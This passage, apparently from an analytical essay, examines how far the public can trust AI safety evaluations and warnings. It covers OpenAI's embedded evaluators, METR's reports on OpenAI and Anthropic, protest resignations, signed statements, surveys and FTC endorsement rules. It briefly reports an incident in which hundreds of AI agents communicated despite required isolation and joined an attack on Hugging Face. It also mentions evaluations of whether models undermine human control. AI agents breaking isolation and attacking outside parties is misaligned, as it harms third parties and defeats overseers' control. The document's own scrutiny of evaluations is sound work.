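| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers; publishes some findings |
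| METR | Unwanted behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site; public results on released models only |

This is much more access than a launch quotation requires, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Nobody could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation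 with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the program gives deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September.

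The approved list makes the interviews weaker evidence. Suppose that 5 of the 100 people who work on a model know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviewed 20 of the 100 at random would have a 68 percent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If OpenAI picked the 20, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 100 percent, and readers couldn't tell which.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right. Readers can credit OpenAI for the access and still judge each report by what the assessors saw.

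### Who pays, and who controls the report

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In Gujarat, by contrast, the plants had no say in which auditor they got.

Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing so much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might receive another offer still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Such work may be very useful to OpenAI's engineers, but readers shouldn't treat it as an audit.

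OpenAI can see Transluce's report in advance and ask Transluce to remove non-public information. It also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and these are the models that embedded assessors are best placed to study. The public won't see the full report, but it will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management.

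Apollo's terms are more detailed. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps rumors out of the report but also lets OpenAI delay the publication of an inconvenient fact.

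However, Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls rights like this "meta-transparency". They matter because readers can hold a refusal against OpenAI only if they know about it.

Apollo has already used its freedom to describe the pilot's limits. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a conclusion about its main questions. If Apollo reports that it couldn't tell, that will be more useful than a confident endorsement from someone who never investigated. But OpenAI could still name Apollo in a system card, and many readers would take that as approval.

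### METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic

METR published two investigations in 2026 that show what this kind of access can produce. OpenAI asked outsiders to look into the Hugging Face incident, which led to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

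| | OpenAI, published August 26 | Anthropic, published November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six days on the premises; more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of agents at work | The private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive other internal data |
| Company's power over the text | Could redact non-public information | Could redact non-public information |
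| What the company removed | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report says so | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it had accepted free access to models and computing credits. It also depends on companies for future access, which gives it some reason to avoid offending them.

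The August report concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* lists what the investigation did not cover, including earlier episodes during training and OpenAI's own response. A reader who learned only that outsiders had investigated might assume they had checked whether OpenAI fixed the problem.

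OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the 91-page outside report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand. Readers could therefore compare two accounts that neither side had adjusted to match the other, although both relied on OpenAI's records.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong responded to the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* by criticizing OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have, required by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR itself has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations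 of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models and analyze their training data.

METR found in its November report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

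METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence for them to avoid helping other AI developers. That reason is plausible, because rivals would value a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. Amodei's September promise covered "key findings", so Anthropic could keep it while withholding nearly all the supporting evidence.

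Readers of the November report must therefore again take somebody's word for it. But METR is competent to judge the question, saw the evidence and could say what was missing, which is more than most quoted experts can offer.

The access also let METR check what Anthropic told the public, which a professor quoted in a press release could not have done. In its public August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The version METR read was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative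 than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Any bias from METR's wish for future access should favor Anthropic, so the disagreement deserves somewhat more weight than the agreement.

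Few people will read a split verdict like this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized METR as finding that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That one-line summary is fair, but it leaves out the wide range and the redactions.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Outside checks will soon become more common. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September. OpenAI describes its embedded assessors as part of its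 effort to meet those commitments.

If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the usual system in Gujarat, where auditors passed most of the plants that broke the limit. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls also aren't due until January 31, 2027, so auditors hired in December may start work before anyone has settled what they should check the companies against.

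The comparison has limits, because an AI auditor who misses something serious may face more publicity than a pollution auditor in Gujarat did, and some evaluators have reputations to lose. In the usual Gujarat system, auditors had little to fear from filing a false report because hardly anyone repeated their measurements. An AI auditor would be in the same position if nobody else could see the evidence.

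### Does the public notice the safeguards?

The public gives researchers only modest credit for protecting their independence. Besley and colleagues (2019), in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, asked Americans about an imaginary study of trans fats, much as in the earlier experiments with Kellogg's. This time, the description sometimes included a safeguard: a rule separating the funders from the research, an independent advisory board, or a promise to publish all data and analyses.

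In the first experiment, 1,263 people rated the fairness of research on a seven-point scale, and Kellogg's involvement lowered the ratings by about 1 to 1.3 points. The arm's-length rule raised them by 0.42 points and the advisory board by 0.28. Publishing the data raised them by 0.17, which could be due to chance. The title's "little influence" slightly understates the effect of the arm's-length rule, which offset about two-fifths of the drop when Kellogg's worked with a university.

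In the second experiment, with 1,076 people, one safeguard was better than none, but two or three were no better than one. People seem to judge fairness mostly by who is taking part. With a company involved, fairness ratings averaged 4.45 without safeguards and 5.20 under the best combination. When an advocacy group replaced the company, the lowest average was 5.51.

The participants were online volunteers judging research that had not happened, and the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't identify the partners and the safeguard afterwards. Readers outside the study may not notice the safeguard. On the other hand, a vivid account of how evaluators used their independence, such as METR's correction of "less than two", might persuade people more than a list of rules.

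An experiment on genetically modified food suggests why safeguards do so little to raise trust. In 2016, most of its 1,097 American participants read a press release about a new soybean from either a company or a university. Some versions added that the organization registered its studies in advance, published its data and explained its analyses. This openness raised overall trust a little and reduced skepticism toward the researchers, but it did not make them seem more competent or better intentioned. Participants trusted the university more than the company on every measure.

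Nearly half of participants believed that scientists usually have to publish their data, and only 20 percent knew that they don't. People may similarly assume that every outside evaluator of an AI system can publish whatever it finds. If so, they won't trust an evaluator that can publish freely any more than one that can't. This would also fit the survey by Barrios and colleagues, in which waiving a right to review impressed economists but hardly affected the public.

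An AI company that gives evaluators real independence may therefore gain little public trust from it, at least at first. A company interested only in its image might do better to hire evaluators from a famous university under a contract that does little to protect their independence.

### Would certifying evaluators help?

Most people will never read an evaluator's contract, but they could rely on a certificate instead. A certificate might also raise trust in evaluators who don't deserve it, since Prissé and colleagues found that merely mentioning outside standards raised trust in imaginary companies.

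Auditors in Gujarat needed official certification, but they still passed most of the plants that exceeded the particulate limit. Certification can confirm that auditors know how to take a measurement, but they also need a reason to report the result truthfully.

A standard can cover the conditions under which evaluators work as well as their skill. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations, and Transluce says it will use it to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot. In *Trustworthy third party evaluations foundations*, OpenAI says that the most useful reports also specify which claim a test was meant to address. Both practices would help a journalist or regulator compare evaluations. But if an evaluator documents its own work, readers still have to trust its account.

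A certifier could borrow the back-check used in Gujarat by sending a second team to repeat a random part of an evaluation, without telling the company or the first team in advance which part. Before the first evaluation began, the company would have to agree to give the second team access to the same model and records. This would work best for safety claims about something measurable, such as how often an age check mistakes a minor for an adult.

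## What do warnings and signed statements by scientists tell the public?

People tend to believe speakers who seem to be speaking against their own interests, so a warning from inside an AI company can persuade people who ignore the company's reassurances. But AI companies may also gain from warning about AI, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a warning hurt the company. When scientists sign a joint warning, even a thousand signatures don't show what share of experts would accept the text.

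### The criminal who wanted stronger courts

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, 1966) tested whether a distrusted speaker could persuade people by arguing against his own interest. Participants read an argument for either stronger or weaker courts. Each argument came from either a respected public official or a convicted criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano.

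Napolitano, a criminal, persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, and readers' opinions moved slightly the other way. He was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stronger courts, because readers could less easily dismiss that argument as self-interested.

Many Americans also distrust the leaders of AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45 percent had no trust in them at all. An executive who calls AI dangerous may therefore persuade people who would dismiss the same executive's praise for it.

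In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) had participants read a speech in which a political candidate took the environmental side in a dispute over a company that was polluting a river. They gave participants different information about the candidate's background and audience. The speech was more persuasive when it went against what this information led participants to expect, for example when the candidate gave it to supporters of business.

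Eagly and colleagues distinguished two suspicions that a speaker can remove by taking an unexpected position. One is that the speaker knows the truth but tells the audience something more convenient (reporting bias). The other is that the speaker honestly reports a distorted view of the facts, perhaps because of their background (knowledge bias).

When a safety researcher gives up a job to warn about human extinction from AI, the resignation is strong evidence that the researcher is sincere but much weaker evidence that the researcher is right. The researcher has little reason to lie, but may have joined the company because they already believed AI could be catastrophic, and then worked for years among people who agreed.

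### Boards that recommend stricter rules

People may also judge a group of scientists by whether they like its advice. In 2017, the US Environmental Protection Agency restricted which academic scientists could serve on its key science advisory boards. The agency said it was protecting the boards' integrity, while critics saw an attempt to make them friendlier to industry. In *Industry‐Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate*, Árvai, Gray and colleagues (2020) used scenarios based on real deliberations to describe imaginary boards with different mixes of academic and industry scientists. Participants learned what each board had recommended, then rated how legitimate the board was and how satisfied they were with it.

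Boards that recommended stricter risk management got higher ratings for satisfaction and legitimacy. Participants suspected boards dominated by industry scientists of wanting to protect business, but the mix of members had no effect on either rating. According to the paper's full title, industry-dominated boards seem legitimate only when they recommend stricter policies. This is a little misleading, because academic boards also got higher ratings when they did.

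The Napolitano experiment would suggest a different result. If people gave scientists extra credit for testifying against their own interests, strict advice should have helped industry scientists more than academics. Árvai and colleagues think people instead used the decision as a shortcut for judging how well the board had deliberated. The studies also measured different things, and people can accept a board as legitimate without changing their minds about the risk.

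Caitlin Drummond and some of the same researchers surveyed about 900 US residents for *Public Perceptions of Federal Science Advisory Boards Depend on Their Composition* (2020) and found that a board's membership did affect how people saw it. Perhaps people judge a board by its members when they know little else about it, and by its advice once they know what it recommends.

How strict scientists are is a poor guide to whether they are right. An AI company's advisers who recommend delaying a product for a bad reason could look principled, while an evaluator who correctly finds a low risk could look beholden to the company. Since most Americans want tighter control of AI, distrust of correct low-risk findings may be common. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. A reader who trusts only bad news would dismiss that conclusion however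 good the evidence was.

### When companies warn about their own technology

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI described America's most advanced models as dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing before release. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press examined what the companies might gain from these warnings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her the companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms for their own safety rules. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

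Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves."

The warnings could have hurt the companies. President Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX", and the companies were asking for rules that his administration opposed. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic warned investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because a company selling shares has a strong legal incentive to list anything that might go wrong. Investors can sue if it hides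 a risk.

Warnings can also make a product sound impressive. If a company warns that its models could soon improve themselves, an investor may take this as a sign that the company is ahead. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, accuses Anthropic of warning about such self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The warnings evidently didn't scare investors away, though nobody can say whether the company would have raised more or less without them.

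How much a company's warning should worry a listener depends on whether the company could benefit from issuing it. Suppose 60 percent of companies with dangerous technology would warn about it, and a listener starts out 50 percent confident that the danger is real. If warnings hurt the companies that issue them, perhaps only 10 percent of companies with harmless technology would issue one, and a warning should raise the listener's confidence to about 86 percent. If warnings also attract money and influence, perhaps 40 percent of companies with harmless technology would issue one, and the listener's confidence should rise only to 60 percent. A warning that may benefit the company is therefore weaker evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence of safety.

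Timing is the first of three details that can help a listener choose between the readings. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that the problem of making powerful AI systems reliably safe was still unsolved. A share sale in late 2026 can't easily explain that statement, although a reputation for caution was already useful to Anthropic in 2023 for recruiting staff and raising money.

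The public learns more from a company's warning when it is specific to that company's own products. A carmaker loses little by saying that driving is dangerous, since this is equally true of its rivals' cars, but it loses much more by publishing how often its own brakes failed. General warnings about superhuman AI resemble the first statement. Anthropic came closer to the second when it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for its own new models.

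Actions are a third kind of evidence. OpenAI's pause in training is better evidence of concern than a speech, because idle computers and delayed products cost money. Readers would need to know how long the pause lasted, what prompted it and whether it delayed a release to judge how much better.

A sincere warning can still draw attention away from other problems. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC News that a focus on existential risk distracts from present dangers, such as the use of AI in weapons. Her objection is about which risks the companies choose to discuss, so she could be right even if their warnings are accurate.

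### Employees who speak out

When an employee resigns in protest, the employee's loss is usually clearer than the company's. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 with a post on X that called for a pause. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but that they justified racing by assuming no rival would behave as responsibly.

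Working at the company put Coxon in a good position to describe his colleagues' attitudes, but it didn't give him evidence for his forecast of what superhuman AI would do, because no one there could observe systems that didn't exist yet.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, responded to Coxon without resigning. He thought the company was making a real effort but wasn't sure it would solve alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He also considered today's models low risk, The Rundown AI reported. His doubt about alignment looks worse for his employer than his view of today's models, so a reader who knows nothing else should give the doubt more weight, because people have less reason to say things that go against their own interests. But his willingness to express that doubt is also a reason to take his view of today's models seriously.

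Companies can benefit even from a resignation. Burke reported that Anthropic and OpenAI treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to publicize their safety work. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives another example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026). According to Soares, Dario Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him whether AI could kill all humans, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately. Soares is a long-standing critic of AI companies, but Coxon's own words support him on this point.

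### Three signed statements

Scientists who don't want to resign can sign a public statement instead. The Center for AI Safety published the best-known early example, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, in May 2023. It calls for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. City AM also describes this request in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

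| | May 2023 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people signed | One sentence on the priority of extinction risk | A request for an international effort on ways to slow AI | Three sentences of criticism of Anthropic |
| Number of signers | Hundreds | 1,134 on July 28 | Over 1,000 by November 24 |
| Expertise and access | Many leading AI researchers, plus other public figures | Staff of AI companies, from chief scientists to recruiters | Some AI researchers, many scholars from other fields, and campaigners |
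| How many people the organizers asked | Not public | Not public | Not public, and anyone could sign online |
| Possible interests | Signers included heads of AI companies | Signers' pay depends on AI companies | Signers included competitors and campaign groups |

The 2023 list labels each person as either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure", which is more helpful than what most petitions provide. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are listed as scientists, and the musician Grimes as a notable figure. But the labels don't show whether a scientist is independent. Amodei appears as an AI scientist, although he also ran a company that stood to gain or lose from any new rules.

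The CAIS statement on extinction risk gives no probability and proposes no policy. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and people who put it at 90 percent could both sign it. This made it easy for many people to agree on the text, but readers can't tell from it how worried the signers were. CAIS said it wanted to make it widely known that a growing number of experts took severe risks seriously, and the statement did that well. Anyone who believed that no serious scientist worried about extinction could see from the first few names that this was false.

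The July 2026 signers were much closer to the technology. A saved copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Amodei. It also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. These last three may know their companies well, but a recruiter doesn't necessarily know more than an outside computer scientist about how fast AI research can safely go.

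Signing probably carried little risk for most signers. They asked governments to prepare an international slowdown, which would restrain their employers' rivals too. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so junior employees among the company's 533 signers had little reason to expect trouble for doing the same. Still, 267 people signed anonymously. Some may have feared for their jobs, and others may have wanted to stay out of the news. Readers can't know anonymous signers' reasons or check their expertise.

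Coxon is also on the July list. His signature counts the same as Amodei's, although two months later Coxon resigned over Anthropic's conduct while Amodei went on running the company. They could agree that a brake is worth having but disagree about whether to use it.

### The case against Anthropic

The November statement is harder to assess because it combines several claims. The signers accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and racing to build AI that improves itself. They conclude that the company is unsafe and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

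Readers can check some claims about AI safety without relying on anyone's signature. For example, Constantin reports the charge that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, which readers can check by comparing the two versions of the policy. Whether the change made Anthropic's models more dangerous is a matter of expert judgement, so a signature could help there if the signer had studied the question.

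Early on, the statement's website listed 92 names with titles. By a generous count, about a quarter of them had built or researched AI systems, including Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, and Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scholarly association. About a dozen were mathematicians, including three winners of the Fields Medal. Anderson's ladder of competence ranks a brilliant number theorist well below a specialist when judging whether an AI company's safeguards work. None of the 92 gave Anthropic as a current employer. The website's form let anyone add a name after confirming an email address.

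Many signers also had interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's, and Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company. Several others lead groups that campaign to pause AI, and one heads the Authors Guild, whose members have fought AI companies over copyright. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, for a token salary of one dollar. Readers who are skeptical of praise from a company's paid adviser should also be somewhat skeptical of criticism from its rivals, though these ties don't make the charges false.

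The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described its role in the statement in two ways. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it said it had "joined" a coalition in signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in the CAIS newsletter that the organization had led the statement. Both can be true, but someone who read only the press release could think CAIS was just another supporter rather than the organizer.

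The variety of the signers makes the statement more credible. Hendrycks said that they "disagree on almost everything", and the list includes both people who want to halt AI and people who want to build it as fast as possible, so a single bias probably doesn't explain why they all signed. But they may have signed for different reasons. A campaigner for a pause may think Anthropic is building AI too fast, while an advocate of open models may think the company wants rules that would shut out competitors. The signers agree more clearly about Anthropic's ambitions than about how its models will behave.

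Anthropic's September reply to Burke had already answered part of the criticism. If the company has called for regulation for years, it did not take up the cause just to sell shares. The reply doesn't settle whether the particular rules Anthropic favored would mainly have helped the company itself.

The statement also does not compare Anthropic with its rivals. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded the leading AI companies on safety and gave Anthropic the highest mark, a C+. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the November statement. The grade and the statement are consistent, since the safest of several companies may still be unsafe. But a customer choosing between chatbots could easily read "not a safe AI company" as advice to switch to a competitor that the same signers might consider worse.

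### Why the number of signatures isn't a measure of consensus

To get from a number of signatures to the share of experts who agree, a reader needs three other numbers. If *N* is the number of experts, *a* the share who hear about the statement, *p* the share of those who agree with it, and *s* the share of those in agreement who sign, then

$$\text{expert signatures} = N \times a \times p \times s$$

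Readers of a signed statement want to know what share of experts agree with it, but the number of signatures gives only a minimum. If 20,000 experts all hear about the statement and 1,000 sign, at least 5 percent agree. The true share could be 10 percent, if half of those who agree sign, or 50 percent, if a tenth of them do.

Opponents of a warning can also collect many signatures. The Global Warming Petition Project, often called the Oregon Petition, collected more than 31,000 from Americans with science degrees who denied that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic man-made warming. About 0.3 percent of the roughly 10 million Americans who qualified to sign did so, and few of the signers were climate scientists.

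People nevertheless seem to take the number of signatures as a sign of what scientists think. Sander van der Linden, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested this on 2,167 Americans in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. Telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists agree raised their estimate of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. Showing them the petition lowered it by about 9 points. When people saw both, the effects roughly canceled out, even though the consensus message gave the share of relevant experts who agreed and the petition gave only a total number of signatures.

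When people also learned beforehand that some of the petition's signatures were fake and that fewer than 1 percent of its signers had a background in climate science, their estimate of the consensus rose by about 13 points despite the petition. A journalist reporting on a statement about AI could provide similar context by including how many signers work on the question and who was eligible to sign.

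Adding up signatures from different statements would count many people twice. At least 16 of the 92 people named early on the November list had also signed in 2023, including Tegmark and Hendrycks. So had Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, who also signed in July 2026.

### How audiences react when experts disagree

A reader who sees Anthropic's safety claims and the November statement in the same week must make sense of a dispute. Michael Smithson's *Conflict Aversion* (1999) found that people prefer experts who agree on a vague answer to experts who give precise but conflicting answers, even when both leave them equally uncertain. People also think less of sources that disagree. Two honest evaluators who publish different failure rates for the same age check could therefore look less credible than two who both call it "fairly reliable", even though the first pair gave the public more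 information.

People also differ in how they explain disagreements between experts. *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement* (Nathan Dieckmann, Branden Johnson and colleagues, 2017) surveyed Americans about disputes over 56 forecasts. Those with little education or little knowledge of a topic were most likely to think the experts were incompetent. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable tended to suspect financial or ideological bias, while the most educated more often blamed the complexity of the subject. All three explanations have some merit in AI, and a person who settles on one may miss the others.

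In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy*, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014) found that a modest share of dissenting scientists was enough to reduce Americans' support for environmental policy. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Derek Koehler (2016) told participants how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling issues on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they were evenly divided, even though they had the full count.

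A news story that quotes one scientist who trusts Anthropic and one who signed against it may have the same effect, and readers don't even have a count of the scientists on each side. They can still check whether the two scientists are discussing the same claim. Hubinger's view that current models are low risk is compatible with the signers' view that Anthropic is acting recklessly, because much of the signers' criticism is about models Anthropic hasn't built yet.

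### What a survey adds

A survey of AI researchers asks everyone on a list, so it can show how many disagree or are unsure. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They ran the survey in October 2023, five months after the *Statement on AI Risk*, and 2,778 researchers answered.

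Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers were evidently optimistic on balance but still saw a serious risk of catastrophe, and a list of signatures can't show that they held both views. About 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had.

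The survey shows what share of its respondents held a view, but only about 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If 38 percent of those gave at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, the share among everyone contacted could in theory be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent, depending on the views of those who did not respond. The true figure is probably much closer to 38 percent, because the invitation gave few hints about the questions. Researchers therefore could not easily decide to take part because of their views on extinction, whereas people sign a petition because they agree with it.

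Publishing on machine learning also doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophes, and the researchers' answers shifted when the questions were worded slightly differently. AI has advanced enormously since 2023, so researchers may now give quite different answers.

The survey also can't settle the dispute over Anthropic, because it concerned the future of AI as a whole. A more useful survey would take a random sample of researchers who study AI safety, including company employees, and pay them to read the same evidence about each leading developer. The respondents could estimate specific risks, such as the chance that a company will release a model that its own rules forbid, and disclose their employers and funders. Even a few hundred answers, published with the response rate, would be better evidence of expert opinion than another thousand signatures.

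## What do the rules require of an expert endorsement?

US advertising rules require an expert who endorses a product to have the relevant expertise and to have examined the product properly. If the expert has a tie to the seller that readers wouldn't expect and might care about, the advertisement has to disclose it. If regulators applied these rules strictly, much of the praise in AI launch announcements would be risky to publish. But no regulator appears to have applied them to a scientist who vouched for an AI company's safety, and it is unclear whether they cover statements to policymakers or investors.

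### The Endorsement Guides

The main US rules are the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), known as the Endorsement Guides. They explain how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) interprets section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Guides are not law themselves, so the FTC could take action against a company that ignored them, but it would have to prove that the company had broken the Act.

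The Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. The message can promote a company or a whole industry, so "this lab takes safety seriously" can be an endorsement, just as praise for a model can. A film critic's review becomes an endorsement when the studio quotes it in an advertisement, and the advertisement is deceptive if the excerpt distorts the review. An AI evaluator who never meant to promote anything could become an endorser in the same way.

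Experts have to meet two further requirements. First, they need the expertise that the advertisement implies. A car advertisement that quotes an "engineer" is deceptive if the person is a chemical engineer. Second, they must have examined the product as thoroughly as another expert would need to before reaching the same conclusion. A doctor who says a drug will safely lower cholesterol can't rely on letters from happy customers or a study of rodents. These requirements roughly match competence and access to the evidence, two of the four conditions for warranted trust.

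A company is responsible for what it hides from an expert who endorses its product. In one of the FTC's examples, a drug company shows a dermatologist a sound study of an acne treatment but withholds a larger one that found no significant benefit. If the dermatologist then calls the treatment "clinically proven", the company is liable but the dermatologist is not.

Endorsements can also go out of date. If a paint company reformulates a paint that a builder endorsed, it must check that the builder still holds that view before reusing the endorsement. AI companies change their models far more often than most paint companies change their formulas, so an endorsement of one version may need renewing within months.

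The disclosure rule covers any connection that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement, unless the audience would expect it. Payment counts, and so do free products and early access, even if the company asks for nothing in return. Disclosure is required when a significant minority of the audience doesn't know about the connection. The disclosure must be hard to miss, so a line on the endorser's profile page is not enough.

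### Three invented cases

Suppose an AI company pays a computer science professor $10,000 for advice, then quotes the professor at a launch: "These are the strongest safeguards against biological misuse I have seen." The claim compares products, so the professor should have tested this model against its competitors or have solid experience with them. The quotation also implies expertise in biological weapons, which a computer scientist may lack. If the professor only watched a demonstration, the quotation is probably deceptive, and both the company and the professor could be liable.

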